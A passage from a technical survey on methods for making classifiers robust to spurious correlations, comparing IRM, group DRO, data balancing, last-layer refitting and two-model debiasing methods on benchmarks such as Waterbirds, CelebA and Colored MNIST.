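A large network can use the background for the majority and memorise the exceptions, so conflicting examples do not keep the high loss assumed in the calculations so far. An example with margin m contributes −m/(1 + eᵐ) to the derivative in the IRM penalty. At m = 10 that is −0.0005, and its square is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the penalty stays close to zero even with λ = 1,000. The VREx variance is also close to zero, because every environment has a loss near zero. A network that has memorised all 240 bias-conflicting images in Waterbirds therefore incurs almost no penalty under either method, however the images are divided into environments. Example weights have the same weakness, and early stopping and strong regularisation partly remedy it in both cases.

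This weakness does not show up on Colored MNIST, because a quarter of the labels are wrong. A small network needs a while to memorise that many wrong labels, so the losses stay well above zero during a short training run.

Timing matters because the penalty usually starts weak. Jeon and colleagues gave it a weight of 1 for the first 500 training steps and 100 afterwards. Their smallest training set with a spurious correlation had 49 images, fewer than one batch of 128. By the time the weight increased, the network had seen each image hundreds of times and had probably fitted most of them.

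### Choosing the penalty on biased data

Accuracy on held-out images from the training environments is a poor guide for choosing λ. On Colored MNIST, the colour rule scores 85% on such images and the shape rule 75%, so choosing by accuracy favours a λ too small to remove colour. Ye and colleagues recognised this and chose the settings for Colored MNIST and CelebA with validation data that followed the test distribution, and those for NICO with a balanced validation set. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but practitioners rarely have such data, and anyone with a balanced set of labelled images could use it for more than tuning.

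Yang and colleagues found an average loss of 15 points when they used the usual criterion of stopping training at the peak of overall validation accuracy. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the loss was 30.9 points. Their substitute criterion, accuracy on the worst label, would not help on Colored MNIST because the colour rule is equally accurate for both labels.

### What the large comparisons found

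Doubts about these methods predate most of the theory. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed and compared 14 algorithms, tuned with the same procedure, on seven datasets. ERM beat most of them. The result mainly concerned unseen domains, and it left open whether some methods do better on that kind of shift and worse when a spurious correlation changes, or the reverse.

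Ye and colleagues tested that possibility with 16 algorithms, including ERM, on four datasets dominated by diversity shift (PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17) and three dominated by correlation shift. They used a two-layer perceptron on Colored MNIST and a ResNet-18 on the other datasets. The ResNet-18 started from ImageNet weights except on NICO, because NICO's classes overlap with ImageNet's. For each algorithm and dataset, they ran three searches of 20 random hyperparameter settings and averaged the scores of the best setting from each search.

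| Method | Four diversity-shift datasets | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.5% | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
| DANN | 69.6% | 24.5% | 86.0% | 69.4% |
| CORAL | 69.5% | 30.0% | 86.3% | 70.8% |
| MMD | 69.7% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 70.3% | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| VREx | 70.0% | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% |
| SagNet | 70.4% | 30.5% | 85.8% | 69.8% |
| RSC | 71.1% | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% |

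SagNet trains a network to ignore image style, and RSC switches off the features a network currently relies on most. The other eight algorithms gave similar results. Two methods reached the best CelebA score, 87.5%, but they beat ERM by less than ERM's standard error of 0.6 points.

The Colored MNIST column mostly follows the theory. DANN and CORAL gained nothing over ERM, while IRM and VREx, which can use the difference between 10% and 20%, gained a great deal. MMD appears to be an exception because it also beat ERM, but it probably did not learn to use shape. Its 50.7% is almost exactly what guessing would give, and it varied by only 0.1 points between searches. A strong enough penalty can make the features of all images the same, which matches the domains perfectly and leaves the classifier to guess. Since ERM scores 29.9%, a search that keeps the best result on test-like data would select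 such a network. IRM and VREx are only 10 and 6 points above guessing, and IRM is still about 13 points below the 73.0% that Pezeshki and colleagues obtained from grey images.

On CelebA and NICO, neither IRM nor VREx was clearly better than ERM. One likely reason is the weaker contrast between environments. Another is that ERM already relied mostly on the core features, which left less room for improvement. It scored 87.2% on CelebA and 72.1% on NICO, whereas a rule that used only gender would score 50% on this CelebA test set and one that used only the setting would score 10% on NICO. Ye and colleagues conclude that current methods remain largely vulnerable to spurious correlations, but for CelebA and NICO it would be safer to say that the methods did not improve on a fairly good baseline.

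Ye and colleagues also conclude that no algorithm consistently beats ERM on both kinds of shift. Their results support this, but are weaker evidence for the stronger claim that each method suits a particular kind of shift. They gave a method a point for each dataset on which it scored above ERM's error bar, and subtracted a point for each on which it scored below. On PACS, ERM's error bar was 0.0 after rounding, so SagNet earned a point for scoring 81.6% against ERM's 81.5%. MMD shares the highest total on the diversity-shift datasets, although its average there is lower than ERM's. VREx has a positive total on the correlation-shift datasets only because of Colored MNIST.

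Ye and colleagues also trained models on ImageNet alone and tested them on ImageNet-V2, an imitation of ImageNet with a surprisingly large estimated correlation shift. ERM scored 32.4%, CORAL 31.9%, SagNet 31.0% and RSC 28.3%. CORAL's score is probably weak evidence about feature matching, because with one training domain CORAL has nothing to match, and its small gap to ERM is within the error of its score.

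All three correlation-shift datasets in this comparison come with labelled environments, and the spurious correlation varies between them, as IRM requires. A pooled dataset such as Waterbirds has no such environment labels, so the IRM results are closer to an upper limit than to what someone with pooled data could expect.

### Matching the training data to the test data

In unsupervised domain adaptation, an easier version of the problem, unlabelled images from the test domain are available during training, so DANN, CORAL and MMD-based methods can match the training features to the test features directly. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on changes in how digits look and on spurious correlations. For the digit tasks, they trained networks on one dataset, such as street-view house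 numbers (SVHN), and adapted them to another, such as MNIST or USPS postal digits. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they trained on the three largest groups and used the smallest (waterbirds on land, or blond men) as the test domain. The digit columns show results with 100 unlabelled test-domain images per class.

| Method | SVHN to MNIST | MNIST to USPS | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no adaptation | 59.6% | 63.4% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
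| DANN | 66.0% | 82.0% | 35.8% | 23.5% |
| MK-MMD | 50.0% | 63.3% | 45.1% | 27.7% |
| CORAL | 75.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% | 31.7% |

DANN and CORAL helped considerably with the digits. On CelebA, DANN, CORAL and MK-MMD (a version of MMD that combines several kernels) all did worse than no adaptation. On Waterbirds, only CORAL did better, by less than its standard error. Kim and colleagues explain that matching input distributions often aligns the spurious attribute instead of the features that matter.

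Label proportions are probably just as important here. Without the waterbirds on land, 22% of the training images show waterbirds, while all of the test-domain images do. If a network classifies the training images correctly and its features match perfectly across the two domains, it must predict "waterbird" for 22% of the test images, which makes its test accuracy 22%. DANN's 35.8% lies between that figure and ERM's 48.4%. Digit datasets do not have this problem when each class is about equally common in both collections.

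Kim and colleagues' method reached 87.3% accuracy on Waterbirds and 85.0% on CelebA. It trains ten classifiers on random subsamples, uses mixtures of their predictions as provisional labels for the test-domain images, and trains the final network against the least favourable mixture. But accuracy was measured on a group whose images all have the same label. A network that always answered "waterbird" would score 100% on Waterbirds, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from recognising birds better. The researchers also used a few labelled test-domain images to choose the settings, although without them the method still scored 83.3% on Waterbirds and 76.0% on CelebA. On Colored MNIST, no method trained without test-domain labels exceeded 7.5%.

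### Changing the style

Style augmentation needs only one domain. Many of these methods describe an image's style by the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel of the network's internal feature maps, and replace them with those of another image:

z_new = σ(z′)·(z − μ(z))/σ(z) + μ(z′).

The network then has to give the same label to z and z_new. If the spurious feature is an overall tint, the replacement breaks its link with the label, which can help even when the dataset has no bias-conflicting examples. But the shapes and position of a lake behind a bird remain after the replacement, as does most of what distinguishes men's faces from women's. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, SagNet, which separates style from content, scored below ERM on both CelebA and NICO. It also failed on Colored MNIST, but that result is weaker evidence because the network was a two-layer perceptron,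 which has no feature maps over positions in the image.

Jeon and colleagues tested a wider range of augmentations. In every training set that had a spurious correlation, 1% of the examples were counterexamples. The next table shows averages over all their combinations of shifts on five datasets. L2D learns to generate new styles, while RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations such as rotations and changes of contrast.

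| Method | Random initial weights | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no augmentation | 62.4% | 81.5% |
| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% |
| SagNet | 61.1% | 81.6% |
| L2D | 66.4% | 82.6% |
| RandAugment | 71.5% | 85.3% |

Jeon and colleagues found that simple augmentation beat the specialised methods. They also found that a method which helps with one kind of shift tends to help with the others, which seems to contradict Ye and colleagues. The size of Jeon and colleagues' training sets may partly explain this, since most had between about 50 and 1,600 images. Augmentation also improved accuracy when there was no shift, so it probably helped the networks learn the core features from little data, which is useful under any shift. Spurious correlation remained the hardest of the shifts.

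The IRM result is a weak test of the method because Jeon and colleagues assume that a model has access to only one source dataset, and they did not design the comparison to supply environments with different conflict ratios. The result does show that, without such environments, IRM can be expected to score slightly below a plain network.

### Using the spurious feature as the environment

When attribute annotations exist, they can define the environments. Yang and colleagues benchmarked IRM and MMD with environments defined this way and found mixed results. MetaShift is the only dataset they list under spurious correlations alone. In it, most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors.

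| Dataset | ERM, worst group | IRM, worst group | MMD, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 82.6% | 83.0% | 85.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.8% | 63.6% | 69.1% |
| NICO++ | 37.6% | 40.0% | 40.7% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.9% | 67.7% | 68.0% |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.0% |

MMD scored highest of any method in that comparison on MetaShift, although its average accuracy there was two points below ERM's. The smallest MetaShift group holds 8.6% of the training images, so the correlation is mild and matching features conflicts less with predicting labels than it does on Waterbirds. Neither method helped much on the clinical notes, where the main problem is a rare label. Group DRO, which raises the weight of whichever group has the highest loss, reached 72.6% with the same annotations.

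The most extreme case was CXRMultisite, a chest X-ray dataset whose smallest group holds 0.2% of the training images. ERM classified 98.3% of the test images correctly, but none of those in the worst group. IRM raised worst-group accuracy to 8.8%, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points, but lowered average accuracy to 77.5%.

### Inferring the environments

If nobody recorded environments, an algorithm might recover them from the pooled data, but a random division would not work. Two random halves of Waterbirds would each have a conflict ratio of about 5.0%, give or take 0.3 percentage points, and the penalty on a background-only rule would average about 0.0001. Kim and colleagues justify their random subsamples by arguing that some may come to resemble a single subpopulation. On Waterbirds, however, the subsamples are too alike to serve as informative environments. Each has about 948 images,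 including an average of 37 landbirds on water (standard deviation 6), and none has a waterbird on land because the training data contain none.

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) proposed a more deliberate division in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL). They first train an ordinary model, f_ref, as a reference. They then keep it fixed and search for the division of the training set that makes its IRM penalty as large as possible:

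max over q: Σ_e ( d/ds (1/n) Σ_i q_i(e)·ℓ(s·f_ref(xᵢ), yᵢ) at s = 1 )².

Here q_i(e) is the degree to which example i belongs to environment e. Finally, they run an invariant learning method on the resulting environments.

Suppose that f_ref uses only colour and the conflict ratio is 5%. A larger s would lower the loss on every bias-aligned example and raise it on every bias-conflicting one. These effects cancel when all the examples are pooled, and the penalty is largest when the two kinds are in separate environments. The environments then have conflict ratios of 0% and 100%, the largest possible difference, so no rule that relies on colour can be invariant. This split gives IRM the variation between environments that it needs and that the original dataset lacked.

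The result depends on the reference model. If it has memorised the training set, all the derivatives are close to zero and do little to separate the examples. If it relies partly on shape, an awkwardly drawn digit can end up among the bias-conflicting examples. Mislabelled images are neither bias-aligned nor bias-conflicting, but a colour-based reference model sorts them only by whether their colour agrees with the given label.

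No method that infers environments from pooled data can tell from the images and labels alone which feature is core, an ambiguity similar to that of a dataset without conflicting examples. The pooled images and labels of Colored MNIST could also belong to a task with some label noise in which colour is the core feature and shape is the shortcut. EIIL would produce the same environments and the same final classifier for both tasks, so a classifier that ignores colour would be right for one and wrong for the other. EIIL therefore has to assume that an ordinary model relies more on the spurious feature, much as the methods of Nam and Hwang and their colleagues do.

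Recorded environments can break this tie because they add information that the pool does not contain. They can also be easy to obtain, since a record of the hospital, camera or year is often already attached to each image, whereas a group label requires somebody to identify the spurious feature and annotate it. If the conflict ratio differs substantially between environments, and the network has not yet memorised the exceptions, IRM and VREx have a signal they can use.

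## What helps when the bias-conflicting examples are labelled?

If each training bird is labelled as being on land or on water, the bias-conflicting examples are already known, and training can target the small groups directly.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. Other researchers had proposed it for changes in label proportions and data sources before Sagawa and colleagues applied it to spurious correlations in large neural networks. If θ stands for the network's weights and R_g(θ) for the average loss on group g, the objective is

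min over θ; max over g: R_g(θ).

Earlier work had trained on whichever group was currently worst, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. They instead give each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and solve

min over θ; max over q: Σ q_g·R_g(θ).

The two objectives are the same, because the largest possible weighted average puts all the weight on the worst group. Training alternates between two updates:

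1. Draw an example from some group g and compute its loss ℓ. Multiply q_g by e^(ηℓ), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. Take an ordinary gradient step on the network's weights, scaled by q_g.

With η = 0.1, the weight of a group with a loss of 1.0 grows by about 9% relative to that of a group with a loss of 0.1 each time both are drawn. After 25 such rounds, its relative weight is 9.5 times what it was. As the network improves on that group, the weight shifts towards others. The procedure adds less than 5% to the training time.

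Like reweighting, the new objective makes little difference once a network fits every training example, because all the R_g are then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with a strong L2 penalty or early stopping. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in their 2019 experiments.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
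|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until no training errors remain | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

They describe the first row as no improvement, which is true of CelebA but not of Waterbirds.

The L2 penalty was 10,000 times the usual value on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. With a penalty this large, the network cannot fit every training example, so the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. Training accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group fell to 35.7% with ERM but stayed at 97.5% with group DRO, and most of that accuracy held on new images.

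Accuracy still fell more between training and test for small groups, by 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the small group counts as the worst until its loss is well below the large group's. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

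### Balancing the groups

A simpler approach is to fix each group's influence in advance. One can reweight the loss, draw from every group equally often (*oversampling*), or cut every group to the size of the smallest (*subsampling*). Oversampling has the same effect on average as reweighting.

In theory, adaptive weights can do better than fixed ones when the loss is not convex, as with deep networks. Sagawa and colleagues proved that some fixed weighting matches the group DRO solution when the loss is convex in the model's parameters. They also give a non-convex toy case with two data points, in which group DRO reaches a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leaves one of the points with a loss of 1.0.

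In practice the difference is usually small. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) gave each method 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The last column shows how many points the four-dataset average fell when they allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping.

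| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Loss without regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 9.4 |
| Oversampling rare labels | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 6.5 |
| Oversampling small groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 12.0 |
| Subsampling groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 10.3 |

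Among the three methods that use group labels in training, the only statistically significant difference was that group DRO did better than the others on MultiNLI. The spurious feature in that dataset is a negation word, which appears in only a small share of the sentence pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that completely balancing the groups is too strong a correction for such a mild correlation.

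ERM's 85.5% on Waterbirds is far above the 60.0% in the earlier table, mainly because the researchers used group labels to choose its settings and stopping point. When they used average validation accuracy instead, group DRO's mean over the four datasets fell from 80.5% to 65.6%, below the 73.5% that ERM reached with group labels in the validation set only. This is a reason to label validation data first when only a few hundred examples can be labelled.

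### Training on 224 images

Subsampling Waterbirds leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images and discards the other 4,571, or 95% of the training set. Surprisingly, this gave the best Waterbirds score in the table. Idrissi and colleagues infer that either the benchmarks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the remaining data.

Part of the explanation is that discarding data can move the max-margin boundary and reweighting cannot, so discarding works without regularisation. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a related result for max-margin classifiers when the data have heavy tails (extreme values are fairly common). The boundary depends on the most extreme examples, and a large group contains more of them than a small one.

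It also helped that these networks started from ImageNet weights, so they already had useful features for recognising birds. A network that has to learn everything from a few hundred images does badly. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports a worst-group accuracy of 35.6% when every layer was trained from scratch on a balanced Waterbirds set of about 500 images.

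Oversampling with early stopping also leaves more of the data unused than it seems to. The best oversampling run on Waterbirds stopped after three passes. If each pass draws 4,795 images, every group supplies about 3,600 in total. The network then trains on each waterbird on land about 64 times but never trains on about 36% of the landbirds on land. Idrissi and colleagues point out that, in this respect, early-stopped oversampling is a form of subsampling.

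Subsampling is also faster than group DRO, taking a median of 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 39. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first, which seems sensible when the network is pretrained and the smallest group has at least several dozen examples.

### Refitting the last layer

All of these methods change how the whole network trains. *Deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed, changes only the end of it:

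1. Train a network with ERM on the biased data, without group labels.
2. Discard the final layer and pass a separate, group-balanced set of images through the rest. A ResNet-50 turns each image into 2,048 numbers.
3. Fit a new linear classifier to these numbers by logistic regression, with an L1 penalty, which sets many of the weights to zero. Repeat this for ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

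The balanced images come from the validation set. Waterbirds has about 500 of them, far fewer than the 2,048 features, so the penalty matters. Removing it lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7%.

Refitting only the last layer of the ERM networks raised their worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. The earlier layers had not changed, so they must already have encoded the core feature in a form that a linear classifier could use.

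Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by placing the test birds on a plain grey background. A network trained on the usual biased images scored 73.8% on the worst group of ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained without any bias-conflicting examples scored 38.4% and 94.0%. They also found the network's output for a whole image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. When the bird and background point to different classes, a strongly weighted background can therefore determine the prediction even though the network has recognised the bird.

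Shah and colleagues showed that a network's predictions can ignore the core feature completely. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that result, but found that the network's internal features may still contain information about it. Evidence of simplicity bias in a network's predictions therefore does not necessarily mean that the network failed to learn the core feature.

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used the same procedure, refitting the last layer, to study why group DRO works. On Waterbirds, ERM scored 68.8% on the worst group and group DRO scored 90.6%. After refitting, ERM scored 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no robust training method beat ERM by more than one or two points after refitting. Most of group DRO's advantage therefore seems to come from weighting the features better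 in the last layer, which is much easier to fix than the whole network.

The choice of network and pretraining mattered more. Izmailov and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt, a newer image network, with ERM and then refitted its last layer. Its accuracy was 97% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 92% on the worst group of CelebA. On satellite images of 62 kinds of land use, which look very different from ImageNet photographs, its accuracy in the worst region was 50%, though this was the best published result at the time.

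### When there is little to recover

Refitting cannot supply a feature that the earlier layers never learned. On Waterbirds, most of the accuracy it recovers depends on ImageNet pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the features of an ImageNet network that had not been trained on Waterbirds, and it reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy. When they trained the network on Waterbirds from random weights, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%, barely better than guessing. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, a network trained from random weights reached 85.0% after refitting.

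Successful refitting also does not fully prove that biased training taught the core feature. In one experiment, each image had a handwritten zero or one at the top, which was the spurious feature, and a second picture below. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a control network on the top digits alone, then refitted its last layer on whole images. It classified the lower picture with 92.5% accuracy when that picture was another digit, 92.1% when it was a piece of clothing and 61.4% when it was a car or a truck. Features learned for one kind of image can evidently help somewhat with another. Networks trained with a conflict ratio of 1% or 5% did better than this control on all three tasks, so they had learned something about the lower picture. Networks trained without conflicting examples clearly beat the control only on the digits.

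A five-class version of Colored MNIST shows how recovery declines as conflicting examples disappear from the first stage of training. These are worst-group accuracies.

| Conflict ratio | ERM | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 10% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 5% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 0.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 0% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

The same small network scored 94.5% when it trained on data with no correlation. These results slightly overstate how well the method would work in practice, because a tenth of MNIST, thousands of images with randomly assigned colours, was available for refitting. Few people with a biased dataset have that many unbiased images.

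Refitting the last layer also only partly corrects biases that are present throughout the network. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify images by texture when texture and shape conflict. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on images with altered textures, the share of conflicting images that the network classified by shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training a whole network on the altered images had given 81.4%.

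### How few labels are enough?

The 500 balanced Waterbirds images contain about 125 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. DFR therefore learns from conflicting examples that group DRO uses only for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues also refitted on a balanced part of the training set, which has 56 images in its smallest group. Worst-group accuracy fell by less than three points, to 90.2%, even though that group was less than half the size, but the researchers still used the labelled validation set to choose the settings.

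On CelebA, refitting on training images gave a score of only 80.7%. Leaving the blond men out of the first stage and using them only for refitting raised it to 89.0%. The same change raised the score on CivilComments from 58.0% to 66.5%. A likely reason is that the network memorises the images it is trained on. Once it has fitted an image, its features for that image reveal the label, so a classifier fitted to those features learns less about new images. Someone with few labelled conflicting examples may do better to keep them out of the first stage, although this made no difference on Waterbirds (89.9%).

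Kirichenko and colleagues also trained every layer of an ImageNet-pretrained network on the balanced validation images alone, without the large biased dataset. It scored 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, only about four points below DFR on each. None of these experiments shows that a dozen labels would be enough. The comparisons on Waterbirds and CelebA use at least 56 examples from the smallest group, and usually more than a hundred.

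### What happens to average accuracy

All of these methods lose some accuracy on data with the training correlation. The table combines results from Sagawa and colleagues (first three rows) and Kirichenko and colleagues (last two). Each cell shows average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, and then worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
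| ERM | 97.0% / 63.7% | 94.9% / 47.8% | 82.8% / 66.4% |
| Oversampling groups | 95.1% / 88.0% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 81.2% / 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% / 91.4% | 92.9% / 88.9% | 81.4% / 77.7% |
| ERM | 98.1% / 74.9% | 95.3% / 46.9% | 82.8% / 65.9% |
| DFR | 94.2% / 92.9% | 91.3% / 88.3% | 82.1% / 74.7% |

On Waterbirds, DFR lowered average accuracy by 3.9 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 18.0. In the Gaussian model of Pan and colleagues, with a conflict ratio of 5%, ignoring the background lowers average accuracy by 3.9 points and raises accuracy on the conflicting examples by 21. The close agreement is partly luck, but in both cases average accuracy falls because the classifier stops using the background as a cue for birds that are hard to recognise.

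The loss in average accuracy disappears when the test data don't contain the spurious correlation. If all four groups were equally common, the standard Waterbirds model of Liu and colleagues would average 85.4%, while a DFR network that scores 92.9% on its worst group would average at least that much. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common bias-conflicting cases will be in use and how much harm each mistake does.

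Worst-group accuracy can also be high when a model raises many false alarms. Yang and colleagues found a fundamental trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case *precision*. A label's precision is the share of the model's predictions of that label that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share across labels. In CelebA, for example, about 2% of the men are blond. Suppose a model correctly classifies 88% of the blond men and 92% of the others. Among 1,000 men, it would correctly label about 18 as blond and wrongly label another 78 as blond, so more than four in five of its "blond" predictions for men would be wrong.

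### As the smallest group shrinks

If Waterbirds had 10 waterbirds on land instead of 56, subsampling would leave 40 training images. Three passes of oversampling would show each of the ten about 360 times, which could lead the network to memorise them. Oversampling did badly in Pan and colleagues' experiments even when the smallest group had 28 examples. Group DRO would raise the adjustment for that group to 0.63 (with C = 2), but it would still be estimating the group's loss from ten images. DFR does not need conflicting examples in the first stage if the network has good features from elsewhere, but it does need them for refitting. Collecting new ones for refitting is easier than rebuilding the training set, since about a hundred may be enough.

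Recent papers still use these methods as the standard to beat. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe methods that use group labels, including retraining, as the upper bound for debiasing, but object that the labels are impractical to collect. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) report worst-group accuracies for group DRO of 90.7% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, and for DFR of 92.1% and 86.9%. They took these figures from earlier papers, so the agreement with the original results doesn't independently confirm them.

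The "upper bound" also holds only for a given network. Izmailov and colleagues reached 97% on Waterbirds with a ConvNeXt in 2022, so a method that matches group DRO on a ResNet-50 has not reached the best accuracy possible with group labels.

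## What helps when nobody knows which examples conflict?

A network trained on Waterbirds usually learns the background before the bird, so its early mistakes should include most of the birds on the wrong background. Several methods use this to train two models. The first learns to rely on the spurious feature, and the second is trained with extra weight on the examples the first gets wrong. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this pattern debiasing with a biased auxiliary model.

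### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues train both networks at the same time. The biased one minimises the *generalised cross-entropy*,

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For larger q, each example's gradient is its cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, so examples that the network already classifies well count for more.

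Suppose the two labels are equally common, the conflict ratio is 5%, and the network follows the background with 95% confidence. With cross-entropy, the aligned examples push that confidence up as hard as the conflicting ones push it down, so it stays at 95%. With q = 0.7, the factor p^q is 0.96 for aligned examples and 0.12 for conflicting ones. The aligned examples together then push about eight times as hard as the conflicting ones, and the network becomes more confident in the background. The two groups balance only when the network's odds in favor of the background reach about 18,000 to 1, compared with 19 to 1 for cross-entropy.

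The main network minimises ordinary cross-entropy, with each example weighted by its *relative difficulty*,

W = L_B / (L_B + L_D),

where L_B and L_D are the cross-entropy losses of the biased network and the main network on that example. The table shows W in three situations, again with a conflict ratio of 5%. The main network gives the correct label the same probability on both kinds of example.

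| Biased network's confidence in the background | Main network's probability for the correct label | W, aligned | W, conflicting | Conflicting examples' share of all weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 0.07 | 0.81 | 38% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.33 | 0.97 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.98 | 85% |

In the first row, a conflicting example has about twelve times the weight of an aligned one. As the main network improves, L_D shrinks and every weight moves towards 1, so conflicting examples lose their extra emphasis (second row). The generalised loss matters because a more confident biased network prevents this (third row).

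At a conflict ratio of 1%, the method raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0% on Colored MNIST and from 22.7% to 41.4% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Group DRO, which received the colour and corruption labels, reached only 71.3% and 32.1%. This may be because Group DRO has to estimate the loss of each conflicting group from very few images. In Colored MNIST, ten digits and ten colours make 100 groups, and the 90 conflicting ones contain about 600 images in total, or fewer than seven each on average.

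### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues train the two models one after the other:

1. Train a model with ERM for T passes through the data, and collect the training examples it misclassifies. These form the *error set*.
2. Train a new model on data in which each example of the error set appears λ times and every other example once.

On Waterbirds they chose T = 60 and λ = 100. Worst-group accuracy was high for T between 40 and 60 and lower outside that range. A model that trains for too long can fit every example, which leaves the error set empty. Bayat and colleagues avoid this problem by using a helper network that makes predictions only for examples it has not trained on.

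The published error rates make it possible to reconstruct roughly what the error set contained.

| Kind of picture | Training images | In the error set | Share of the data in step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 13% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 137 | 48% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70 | 23% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 16% |

The set contains 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but more than half of it is waterbirds on water, which are bias-aligned. The first model presumably got these wrong because waterbirds are rare. Repeating the set still nearly removes the correlation between bird type and background. In step 2, about 75% of waterbirds and 65% of landbirds have a water background, compared with 95% and 5% in the original data.

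The aligned waterbirds in the error set helped, since worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% when Liu and colleagues removed them. When they instead used the true group labels to repeat only the conflicting examples, worst-group accuracy reached just 75.9%. Repeating those examples 19 times would cancel the correlation, but landbirds would still outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. The error set corrects both the correlation and the class imbalance, partly by accident.

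Which individual images it contained hardly mattered. Replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group gave 86.0%.

The next table shows worst-group accuracy on four datasets, with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
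| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO (uses group labels) | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closes 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO. But it lowers average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA.

The result on CivilComments probably has little to do with identifying conflicting examples. Toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned, and the set contained 97% of the worst group. These rates imply that the first model labelled almost everything "not toxic", so the error set was roughly all the toxic comments. Repeating these comments helps balance the labels, and Liu and colleagues note that simple label balancing does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

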